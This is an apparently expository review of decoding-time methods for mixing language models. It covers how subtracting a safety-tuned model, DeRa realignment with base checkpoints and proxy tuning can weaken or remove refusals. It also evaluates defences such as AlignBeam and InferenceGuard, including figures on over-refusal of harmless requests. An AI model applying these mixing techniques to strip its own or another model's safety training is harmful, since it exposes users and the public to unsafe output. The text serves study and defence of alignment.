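Earlier in 2024, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues had steered a large model at decoding time with a smaller one tuned to be unsafe. Shi and colleagues conclude from their results that such steering doesn't require tuning an unsafe model. In their view, a model that has learned a reward has also learned its reverse.

The formula for recovering a reward ranks responses from most to least favoured, and a minus sign reverses the ranking. With DPO, the training data pairs each safer response with a less safe one, so it contains both ends of the ranking. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of ranking without reversing it. It treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward, with a coefficient that controls how strongly the reward influences decoding.

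But the ranking is only as good as what the model learned. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such implicit rewards with explicit reward models. The two kinds can differ only in how they compute the reward, with the same data, training objective and underlying language model. The implicit ones generalised worse, especially to data unlike their training data, because they relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

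If safety training had mainly taught a model superficial habits, such as beginning certain answers with an apology, subtracting that model would mainly reverse those habits. The answers might look less cautious without containing anything more dangerous. The "opposite" that Shi and colleagues describe is most believable for requests like those in the preference data, which is also where they tested it.

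In their impact statement, they acknowledge that misuse of the method could lead models to produce harmful, offensive or privacy-infringing content, and they point to their own negative-coefficient examples. They then say this is not directly related to their research, which concerns a general algorithm with theoretical guarantees. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of contributions, which includes the ability to handle negative coefficients.

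### Which guarantees still apply

Shi and colleagues define their problem for coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one. Karmakar and colleagues used the same range in 2026 when they varied the balance between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some of the theory still holds for coefficients outside that range.

The basic derivation works for coefficients of either sign, provided that no model gives a possible response a probability of exactly zero, because it only substitutes one formula into another. With ideal models, coefficients of 2 and −1 would exactly reproduce a model trained on twice the first reward minus the second.

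With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the main theorem also holds when a coefficient is negative. It states that the response with the highest combined score is the one to which the reference model assigns the highest probability among all those that reach a certain combined reward. The proof requires the score to rise with the combined reward, which it does whatever the signs of the coefficients.

Dekoninck and colleagues offer separate support that does not involve rewards. They look for the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from several models. The result moves towards models with positive coefficients and away from those with negative ones. Their theorem allows negative coefficients as long as the total is positive. If the total is negative, the problem becomes one of getting as far away as possible, which has no meaningful answer. Coefficients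 of 5 and −4 meet this condition, but the theorem does not cover the quality of the resulting text.

The bound on the loss from imperfect models, 2 × e^C × L, does not hold when a coefficient is negative. Its proof relies on the fact that a weighted product of probabilities can't exceed their weighted sum when the coefficients are positive and add up to one. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the product for "Thanks" is 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8, which exceeds the sum of 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.

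The decoding rules for some of the other penalties fail more obviously. One rule takes a weighted harmonic mean, which for "Thanks" would be 1 / (2/0.6 − 1/0.2), or −0.6, and a probability cannot be negative.

### How errors grow

A different bound works for coefficients of either sign. Let L again be the largest error in log-probability that any model makes on any response. The decoder multiplies each model's log-probability by its coefficient, which multiplies the error too. In the worst case the errors all push the same way, and the combined score is wrong by

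(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_M|) × L

The vertical bars denote absolute value. Converting scores to probabilities can at most double the error, so the loss is at most twice this amount, in units of β.

When the coefficients are positive and add up to one, the sum in brackets is one and mixing doesn't magnify errors. The sum is three for coefficients of 2 and −1, and nine for 5 and −4. If L is 0.1, a response's score could be wrong by a factor of 1.11 in an ordinary mixture and by a factor of 2.46 with coefficients of 5 and −4. The problem is much worse for longer responses. In the earlier example, small errors added up to 5 over 500 tokens, and a ninefold increase would make that 45.

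The worst case requires the two models to err in opposite directions. If both overrate a response by 0.1, the combined error is only 5 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.1. Two models trained in the same way from the same starting point may well share some of their errors, so the typical error could be much smaller than the bound.

Dividing by a tiny probability can give a very unlikely token a huge score. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, when they subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to make text less repetitive. In one case, the large model gave a sensible continuation, "1961", a probability of 0.1, but the highest score went to "NetMessage", which made no sense there. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but this was about 37,500 times the small model's figure.

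Li and colleagues solved the problem by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. Later methods still need this kind of filter. *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts successive stages of computation within a single model, uses the same rule.

Li and colleagues used coefficients of 1 and −1, which add up to zero. MOD's coefficients add up to one, so the first model's probabilities keep some influence, but this only helps up to a point. Given its two probabilities, "NetMessage" would score far below any likely token on which the models agreed if the coefficients were 2 and −1, but above all such tokens if they were 3 and −2.

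Shi and colleagues' published decoding procedure has no filter for implausible tokens. They probably had less need for one than Li and colleagues, because they used two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Li and colleagues compared models of very different sizes. Even so, the examples Shi and colleagues published contain misspellings and odd phrasing at the most negative setting.

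### What the scores measured

The harmlessness scorer came from *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost" model for harm. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores, so Shi and colleagues reversed the sign to get a harmlessness score.

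These scores predict what the crowdworkers would have said. They don't measure whether an answer would help anyone cause harm, and they may be wrong even about how harmful an answer looks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. It classed as unsafe both an answer to a novelist that recommended calling a locksmith and a refusal that called the requested act dangerous and unethical.

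Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training method. Five answers to a prompt produce ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. A safe answer can then get an unsafe score because the other answers were safer. Pandit and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in this cost model because they were proposing a replacement, but their criticism is directly relevant to the figures in the experiment.

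The scorers were also not independent of the models they scored. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) lists the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as the training data for both scorers, and Shi and colleagues tuned their two models on a subset of it. A mixture that moved away from the safer responses in this data was likely to get a worse score from a model trained on the same kind of judgement.

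*LoopCD* includes a control that subtracts a deliberately noisy distribution, to check that the method's improvement comes from the particular predictions it subtracts. A similar control in the safety experiment could have shown how much of the fall in harmlessness came from what the safety-tuned model had learned, and how much from distorting the output in general.

The scores still have some meaning, though. Shi and colleagues use one dangerous request as an illustration, and the mixture complied with it at all four negative settings, giving clearly unsafe answers. However, the examples begin at a safety coefficient of −1, so they don't show whether the helpfulness-tuned model would have complied on its own.

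### Less caution and more capability

A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it refuses or because it doesn't know enough. Subtracting a safety-tuned model acts on refusal by changing which responses are likely. This can bring out knowledge that refusals were hiding, but it doesn't give any of the models facts or skills they didn't learn in training.

Lowering the refusal rate from 30% to 1% in the earlier example would not show whether the other 99% of responses are accurate, vague or wrong. A negative coefficient could even make them less accurate, because the mixture also moves away from any correct warnings or careful qualifications that the safety-tuned model favours.

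The steady helpfulness scores don't establish that the harmful answers would be useful in practice. Dai and colleagues told annotators to rank helpfulness independently of harm, so a harmful answer could score highly for being complete and well organised. In one of their illustrations, the more helpful of two answers to a question about committing murder is the one that complies. A reward model trained on such rankings can recognise an answer that looks useful, but it can't check whether the instructions would work. The experiment also limited text to 200 tokens, which leaves little room for a detailed plan.

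The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca-7B, which had little dangerous knowledge, but it is very important for recent open-weight models because they are far more capable. If such a model has dangerous knowledge that its refusals keep from users, removing the refusals could expose it. Checking for this requires testing the model's capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

Subtraction also requires a suitable pair of models. Shi and colleagues trained theirs for the purpose, from the same starting point and with the same tokenizer, but tuned only one for safety. Someone who downloads a single model trained to be helpful and safe at the same time needs a second model for comparison, and the obvious candidate is the same model before its alignment training.

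## Decoding-time realignment: why the unaligned checkpoint matters

Many developers publish the version of a model from before alignment training alongside the finished one. With both versions, a user can choose how strongly alignment affects the output. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this method DeRa. They wanted developers to be able to find the right strength without repeating alignment training, but anyone who has both versions can also use the method to turn alignment down.

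### One training run, many strengths

The strength of alignment depends on β, which sets how heavily training penalises the model for departing from the reference model. Developers usually look for a good value by training several models with different values of β, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large.

DeRa needs only one of those training runs. Ideally, training at price β gives

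π_aligned(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

and training at a different price, β/λ, would give

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(λ × r(y) / β)

The exponential in the second formula is the one in the first raised to the power λ. According to the first formula, that exponential is proportional to π_aligned(y) / π_ref(y). Substituting this ratio removes the reward:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) × π_aligned(y)^λ

The aligned model's mixing coefficient is therefore λ, and the reference model's is 1 − λ. In practice, the decoder gives each token the score

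reference logit + λ × (aligned logit − reference logit)

The difference in brackets is the change that alignment made to that token's logit, and λ sets how much of the change to apply.

In the earlier example with two possible responses, the reference model refused 20% of the time and training at β = 0.25 raised this to 93%. DeRa can produce other refusal rates from the same two models:

| λ | Equivalent price, β/λ | Chance of refusal | Effect |
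|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 20% | The reference model, with no alignment |
| 0.25 | 1 | 40% | Weaker alignment |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% | Weaker alignment |
| 1 | 0.25 | 93% | The aligned model as trained |
| 2 | 0.125 | 99.9% | Stronger alignment than in training |

At λ = 0.25, the mixture refuses 40% of the time, exactly as a model trained at β = 1 would.

In MOD, the reference model cancels out when the aligned models' coefficients add up to one. DeRa uses a single aligned model, so the reference model cancels out only at λ = 1, where the mixture is just the aligned model. Every other value of λ requires the reference model's predictions.

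DeRa, like MOD, applies the formula for complete responses one token at a time, and the formula is exact only for ideal models. Running two models also doubles decoding time and memory. If developers trained the aligned model without a penalty, a user can still mix the two models' logits, but λ no longer corresponds to a particular penalty strength.

### How closely it matched retraining

Tianlin Liu and colleagues tested DeRa by comparing its output with that of models retrained at each strength of the KL penalty. They began with an artificial task in which a small T5 model earned the full reward for any summary of 40 to 50 tokens. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. The quality of the summaries fell as the reward rose, because a model can satisfy a length rule by copying the original text and cutting it off at the right length.

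The next task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The original aligned model was trained with a regularisation strength of β = 0.1, and DeRa simulated values from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a large Google model, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. It rated some of those made with λ above 1 higher than the original model's, which suggested that the original β had been too high. Retraining with lower values confirmed this. In a second version, with models aligned by direct preference optimisation, the DeRa results suggested a higher β instead.

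PaLM 2 rated DeRa and the retrained models similarly even when λ was above 1. But when the models were tested on whether they gave higher probabilities to the summaries people preferred, the gap between them grew as λ rose. When λ is between 0 and 1, each token's logit lies between those of two trained models, and a higher λ takes it outside that range. DeRa is therefore probably more reliable for weakening alignment than for strengthening it.

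For a third task, the researchers trained a version of PaLM 2 to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything. With λ near zero, the model invented an extra argument about student debt. At λ = 2 it kept to the list, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. These are individual examples, and the alignment training used a dataset of only 91 items.

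The most practical result came from Zephyr-7b, a chat model whose developers had published both the instruction-tuned and the aligned versions. DeRa suggested that halving the strength of alignment would hardly affect its conversation. The researchers then retrained the model at twice the original price, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers marked out of 10, fell only from 7.37 to 7.23. Some other scores changed much more:

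| Version of Zephyr-7b | School mathematics | Truthfulness | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Aligned, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Aligned, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The original alignment had reduced the model's mathematics score by about two thirds, and weaker alignment recovered most of the loss while keeping most of the gain in truthfulness. Developers and users can therefore have good reasons for weakening alignment that are unrelated to bypassing refusals.

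In a separate example with Zephyr, the reference model complied with a request for help with a crime, while the aligned model advised against it. At a much higher λ, the warning became garbled. Tianlin Liu and colleagues did not measure how refusal rates changed with λ, so the evidence that DeRa controls safety behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it controls alignment in general.

Later work has reduced the extra computation needed to run two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the mixture's predictions for a chosen λ. This moves the extra computation from decoding to training and produces an ordinary model with the new strength of alignment stored in its parameters.

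### Borrowing the difference from a smaller model

DeRa requires two versions of the same model. Proxy tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced at about the same time, takes the difference from a smaller pair and applies it to a larger model that has had no tuning. The decoder gives each token the score

large model's logit + α × (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

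where α does the same job as λ. In the main experiments it was 1.

Suppose tuning raises a small model's refusal rate for some request from 20% to 90%. Its odds of refusing rise from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase. If the large untuned model refuses 10% of the time, its odds are 1:9. Multiplying those odds by 36 gives 4:1, or a refusal rate of 80%, without changing the large model's parameters.

Alisa Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one pretrained and one tuned for chat, to steer pretrained versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the results with Meta's own chat versions of the larger models. All figures are percentages:

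| Model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | School mathematics | Toxic responses (lower is better) | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned directly | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| 70B, tuned by proxy | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B, tuned directly | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, and 91% for the 13B models. Results varied widely between tasks. On mathematics it closed only about half the gap for the 70B model, while on truthfulness the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one. The toxicity test gave models hateful statements that they were supposed not to continue. The small tuned model had learned this behaviour, and the difference between it and its untuned version was enough to transfer the behaviour fully to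 the larger model.

The method also worked for narrower skills. A small model trained on school mathematics problems scored 40.6% on its own. Using it to steer the untuned 70B model raised the larger model's score from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% when the 70B model was trained directly. The method helped less with programming. A small coding model scored 68.9% on one test by itself and 70.7% when steering the 70B model, and on a second test the combination scored lower than the small model alone.

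Alisa Liu and colleagues looked at which words proxy tuning made more likely in answers to misleading questions. Many belonged to phrases that challenged the question, pointed out a common myth or declined to answer. In mathematics problems, the method influenced how a calculation was set up more than how its result was stated. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning mostly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge. If so, reducing its influence would leave most of a model's knowledge in place, including any that is dangerous.

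They also varied α from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness rose steadily with α, but answers were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning made the model decline more questions. Users who found a model too cautious could reasonably prefer a lower α.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) reports that when the small and large models have learned very different things in pretraining, the combination can perform worse than either model alone. A difference taken from another model is therefore sometimes a poor substitute for a tuned version of the large model.

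### What a published pair makes possible

Anyone with a published pair of base and aligned checkpoints can choose any strength of alignment by changing one number, which can differ for each request. Tianlin Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, noting that Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both came with base and instruction-tuned versions, which would let people adapt alignment to their own preferences. In their impact statement, they describe the work as part of the effort to make models friendly, safe and harmless, and don't mention that someone might prefer less alignment.

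The published earlier version often differs from the model that alignment training started from. It may be the pretrained checkpoint, which has had no instruction tuning either. DeRa still runs with a pretrained model as the reference, but lowering λ then weakens everything the model learned after pretraining, including its ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions as well as its tendency to refuse. For someone seeking harmful help, the loss of ability partly offsets the drop in refusals.

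Combining the two models may add danger beyond that of the earlier model, which anyone could run by itself. With λ between 0 and 1, the refusal rate in the two-response example never falls below the reference model's 20%. But an intermediate mixture might keep enough of the aligned model's skill at following instructions to be more useful than the earlier model, while refusing less than the aligned one. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) reports that combining a pretrained model with its aligned version can even produce output less safe than the pretrained model's own.

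### Vocabularies and output probabilities

A developer who wants to make such combinations harder could withhold the pretrained checkpoint, restrict the probabilities its hosted service returns, or use a vocabulary that no other model shares.

A private vocabulary offers very little protection. It has no effect on DeRa, because successive versions of one model normally use the same tokens. It does hinder proxy tuning, which adds and subtracts logits token by token. However, people who download a model need its tokenizer to run it, and Alisa Liu and colleagues note that even closed models such as GPT-4 often have public tokenizers. Researchers can also convert token predictions to byte predictions. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes using a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different vocabulary. The combination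 consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one. An unusual vocabulary would mainly inconvenience people with legitimate reasons for combining models, such as adding safety tuning to a model that lacks it.

Restricting output probabilities works better, but only for models that stay on the developer's servers. Alisa Liu and colleagues tried to steer GPT-3.5, whose parameters OpenAI had not published. Its API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written response, so they could not steer outputs longer than one token and tested only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. The questions were about recent news, and the small model used for steering had been trained on articles retrieved for them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain but a small one given such favourable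 conditions.

These limits also prevent harmless customisation. Proxy tuning would let a company adapt a hosted model to its own field without handing over its data for training, while the host kept the parameters private. For this reason, Alisa Liu and colleagues urge developers to share at least the output probabilities. The host has to weigh such uses against the risk that customers will steer the model away from its safety training.

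Restricting access to logits cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can read every logit. It can still protect a larger model that the same developer keeps closed. This may be worthwhile if the developer's smaller open-weight models share a vocabulary with the closed model and could serve as the pair for proxy tuning.

### The pretrained checkpoint

Withholding the pretrained checkpoint does more harm to research. People who want to adapt a model to a new language or purpose often prefer to start from a version that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Scientists need the checkpoint to measure what alignment changed. VentureBeat (2025) explains that some researchers also value pretrained models for their more varied output and for studying how a model stores patterns from its training data.

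Researchers can still do a great deal with the aligned parameters. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a 2025 study from a Georgetown University policy centre, found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them and examine the responses. Most studies that fine-tuned a model or looked inside it needed its parameters. A developer that publishes an aligned model without its pretrained checkpoint permits both kinds of work, but outsiders can't directly observe what the alignment training did.

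Withholding the unaligned checkpoint gives the developer a fairly weak safeguard. Fine-tuning can remove refusals without any earlier version of the model, and proxy tuning can use the difference between another developer's tuned and untuned models. An outsider may also be able to approximate the missing checkpoint. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 only in its fully trained form, and within two weeks the researcher Jack Morris had published an approximation of the smaller model's pretrained version. Withholding the checkpoint does remove the easiest way to undo the safety training, and it may put off people with little skill or patience.

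Developers who withhold the unaligned checkpoint seldom cite safety, and some give no reason. In *Base model*, a 2024 Hugging Face discussion, the user mrfakename asked whether Microsoft would release the pretrained version of Phi-3. A Microsoft employee replied that the company was not expected to do so, at least in the following weeks. Users asked why and said the pretrained version would be very useful for adapting Phi-3 to other languages, but they got no explanation. In December 2024 another user, deltanym, made a similar request to LG. Its research division answered that it had decided to release only the instruction-tuned models "as a result of internal discussions".

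Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, seems to have followed the same pattern. The company, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released it in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full parameters were available on Hugging Face and that the company was focusing on customisation rather than beating competitors on benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes versions in different number formats and a smaller model. On the page for Thinking Machines' *Inkling*, a user soon asked whether the company would also publish the base model, which suggests that the release did not include it.

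Thinking Machines later explained its approach to safety in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The paper's reasoning implies that withholding a pretrained checkpoint achieves little, though it does not discuss the checkpoint directly. The company writes that refusals are not a lasting safeguard because users can remove an open-weight model's safety training. It therefore fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions before deciding to publish. They gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what other open-weight models already offered. If a model passes that test, publishing its pretrained checkpoint should add little danger, unless the checkpoint has dangerous abilities that the fine-tuned versions failed to reveal.

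Thinking Machines also says that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of refusal training comes from open weights, including the discovery that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. This supports giving researchers more to study, although the company suggests vetting the researchers when a model is too risky to publish.

Other developers have published both versions, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2, or every stage, as the Olmo 3 team did. In 2026 OpenEuroLLM, a consortium co-funded by the European Union, published the pretrained model first. Its *Prelude 9B* announces a 9-billion-parameter model, with checkpoints from several points in training, most of the training data and the code. The consortium describes the model as a foundation for research and further fine-tuning, and warns that it has no refusal behaviour and that nobody should use it as a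 chatbot without more training and safety measures. The consortium planned to release a further-trained version a few weeks later, which would let anyone download both.

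## AlignBeam: adding safety at decoding time

A decoder can also use a second model to add safety behaviour the first lacks. Many specialist models need this because adapting a model to a particular field can unintentionally weaken its refusals. AlignBeam, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced in June, mixes a specialist model's predictions with those of a small safety-trained model, called the anchor, for the first few tokens of each answer. Neither model needs retraining, and they don't have to share a vocabulary.

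### How fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can erode safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

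The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Light fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics problems raised compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same medical questions weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues had found no such effect. Differences in training may explain the conflict, but developers can't assume that narrow, technical data is harmless. Specialisation doesn't seem to make models safer either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found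 no significant overall safety benefit.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier from each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, the states for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and furthest in the models that had lost most of their refusals. The damage therefore seems to lie between recognising a harmful request and starting to refuse it, so the opening of the answer is a sensible place to intervene.

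### Mixing across vocabularies

Earlier decoding-time defences usually needed closely related models. *SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses subtraction to push the target model away from the predictions of a model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Together with an adjustment to the target's internal states, this reduced Llama 2's rate of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from 20% to 2.69%. But the harmful model has to come from the same family as the target, and someone has to create it and keep it from being misused.

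AlignBeam needs only an ordinary safety-trained model, which can come from another developer. At each mixed step, the decoder takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text and splits that text with the specialist's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the decoder gives it the score

α × anchor's probability + (1 − α) × specialist's probability

where α is the anchor's mixing coefficient, normally 0.5. If the text becomes several tokens, the standard version ignores it. This happens to about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families.

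Although the paper's title refers to "logit mixing", the formula averages probabilities, whereas MOD multiplies them. The difference matters when a specialist has almost stopped refusing, as in this invented example with equal coefficients:

| First token | Anchor | Specialist | Average | Product rule, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

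Under the product rule, the specialist's tiny probability for "Sorry" is enough to block the refusal, whereas averaging lets the anchor introduce it almost alone. Chan and colleagues found that products consistently beat averages when they combined models for ordinary tasks, where agreement between models is a sign of quality, but a safety defence has to work when the models disagree. AlignBeam also lets the anchor block tokens, because any token outside the anchor's top 50 gets no score during the mixed steps.

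The decoder starts three candidate answers, one from each of the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each candidate with mixed predictions, usually for five more tokens, and the specialist then finishes all three alone. A small judge model rates each candidate's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the decoder returns the one rated least harmful.

A few mixed tokens are enough because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, with α raised to 0.85, mixing three tokens increased refusals on AdvBench from 17.5% to 92.7%, and mixing twenty increased them only to 97.3%.

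### Refusals before and after

Chawla and colleagues tested five models, always with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the anchor. Only the last model in the table shares the anchor's vocabulary. The direct requests come from AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, while WildJailbreak conceals harmful requests in longer passages. All figures are percentages of requests refused:

| Model | Direct requests, before | Direct requests, after | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after |
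|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 34.5 | 88.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B (finance) | 28.1 | 91.1 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct (mathematics) | 11.5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general, pretrained) | 16.9 | 90.8 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general, pretrained) | 84.6 | 92.1 | 16.1 | 20.9 |

AlignBeam worked well on direct requests but hardly at all on WildJailbreak. Chawla and colleagues explain that the mixing covers only the start of the answer, so harmful content can still appear later. The mathematics model sometimes began with a refusal and then complied, so the researchers gave it 20 mixed steps instead of six. They did not test multi-turn conversations or attacks designed specifically against AlignBeam.

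These figures count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot". This makes the improvement look larger, although Chawla and colleagues call the measure conservative. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate for direct requests by this measure rose from 35.1% to 87.8%, while the share of answers that separate judge models rated harmless rose from 63.6% to 95.3%. The two measures differ partly because pretrained models often produce nonsense, which is harmless but not a refusal.

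The phrase count can also miss polite refusals. Chawla and colleagues use this to explain why the finance model's phrase-count score fell on WildJailbreak, and write that its score from the judge rose to 41.4%. But in their results the judge's score was 43.2% without AlignBeam, so it fell too.

It's also unclear how much lost safety AlignBeam restored in these tests. The paper classifies the medical and finance models as base models and says that the mathematics model never learned to refuse. Their low starting rates may partly reflect a lack of safety training rather than its loss.

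A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on conversations about wealth management lowered its safety score on Sorry-Bench, a broad set of unsafe requests, from 83.6% to 75.7%, and AlignBeam raised it to 85.0%. On WildJailbreak, however, AlignBeam lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 81.4% to 62.9%, so a small anchor can evidently interfere with safety behaviour that the larger model still has.

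### What the protection costs

The anchor also makes the specialist refuse more harmless requests. On one set of 100 such requests, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 10% to 26%. LlamaGuard, a separate model that filters requests or responses, refused 38% to 39% of them, but it also caught more of the harmful requests.

A much cruder defence, which starts every answer with a refusal and lets the model continue from there, did nearly as well as AlignBeam. With this defence, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% with AlignBeam, but it also refused 29% of harmless requests. The cruder defence took roughly half as long as AlignBeam.

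AlignBeam barely changed accuracy in the two specialist tests. The mathematics model's score went from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's from 13.1% to 12.7%. But Chawla and colleagues ran these tests with a single candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, so the results don't show how much accuracy the full version preserves. The medical model also scored too low without AlignBeam for the test to show much about whether it kept its medical skill.

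With three candidates, answers took about five to seven times as long. Llama 3.1 8B needed 16.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.3. Completing all three candidates took most of the extra time. A version with one candidate and no judge took about twice as long as the specialist alone and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain. The judge contributes less than its role in the method suggests. When Chawla and colleagues removed it but kept three candidates, refusals of direct harmful requests and unnecessary refusals both rose slightly.

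### InferenceGuard and its guarantee

The evidence for AlignBeam comes entirely from tests. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal guarantee for a different method, InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model scores the text for harm as it grows, and the decoder subtracts each score from the remaining budget. The decoder generates several possible continuations, gives a very large penalty to any that use up the budget, and keeps the most promising.

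In the idealised version, the penalty is infinite. The theorem states that if the best possible way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, its answers will stay within the budget "almost surely", which means with probability one. This depends on several assumptions:

- Costs are never negative. Otherwise, an answer could overspend and later earn the budget back.
- An acceptable answer is always available. If every possible answer exceeded the budget, the expected cost would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.
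- The decoder finds the best way of choosing tokens. A real decoder examines only a limited number of continuations and may miss it.

The theorem also defines safety entirely by the cost model's scores, so a dangerous answer counts as safe if the model gives it a low cost. Ji and colleagues used the cost model from *Safe RLHF*. Pandit and colleagues later found that this model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning.

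In tests by Ji and colleagues, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, as did all the answers from Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training. The roughly 9% of Alpaca answers that exceeded the budget show how far a practical search can fall short of the ideal one. Ji and colleagues left testing against attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers for future work. Their guarantee is stronger than any offered for AlignBeam, but it applies to an ideal decoder and a particular definition of harm.

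### Open releases

Both methods can protect people who want protection, and hosts can impose them on everyone who uses their service. A hospital could run a medical model with AlignBeam for its staff, who would see only the finished answers and could not turn it off. This would help if the hospital lacked the data or computing power to retrain the model.

Chawla and colleagues describe safety alignment as something one model can lend another while it runs. Someone who downloads the medical model can run it without the anchor, and because AlignBeam changes no parameters, the model would then go back to refusing 34.5% of direct harmful requests. A developer could publish the anchor and the decoding code alongside the specialist, but, as with a published filter, the recipient would decide whether to use them.

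A safety repair made to a model's parameters is at least included when someone downloads the model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in the original chat model and strengthens it in the parameters of the fine-tuned one. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, this reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Someone who downloads the repaired model would have to alter it to undo the repair, whereas leaving out AlignBeam takes no work.

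### Why an unusual vocabulary is little protection

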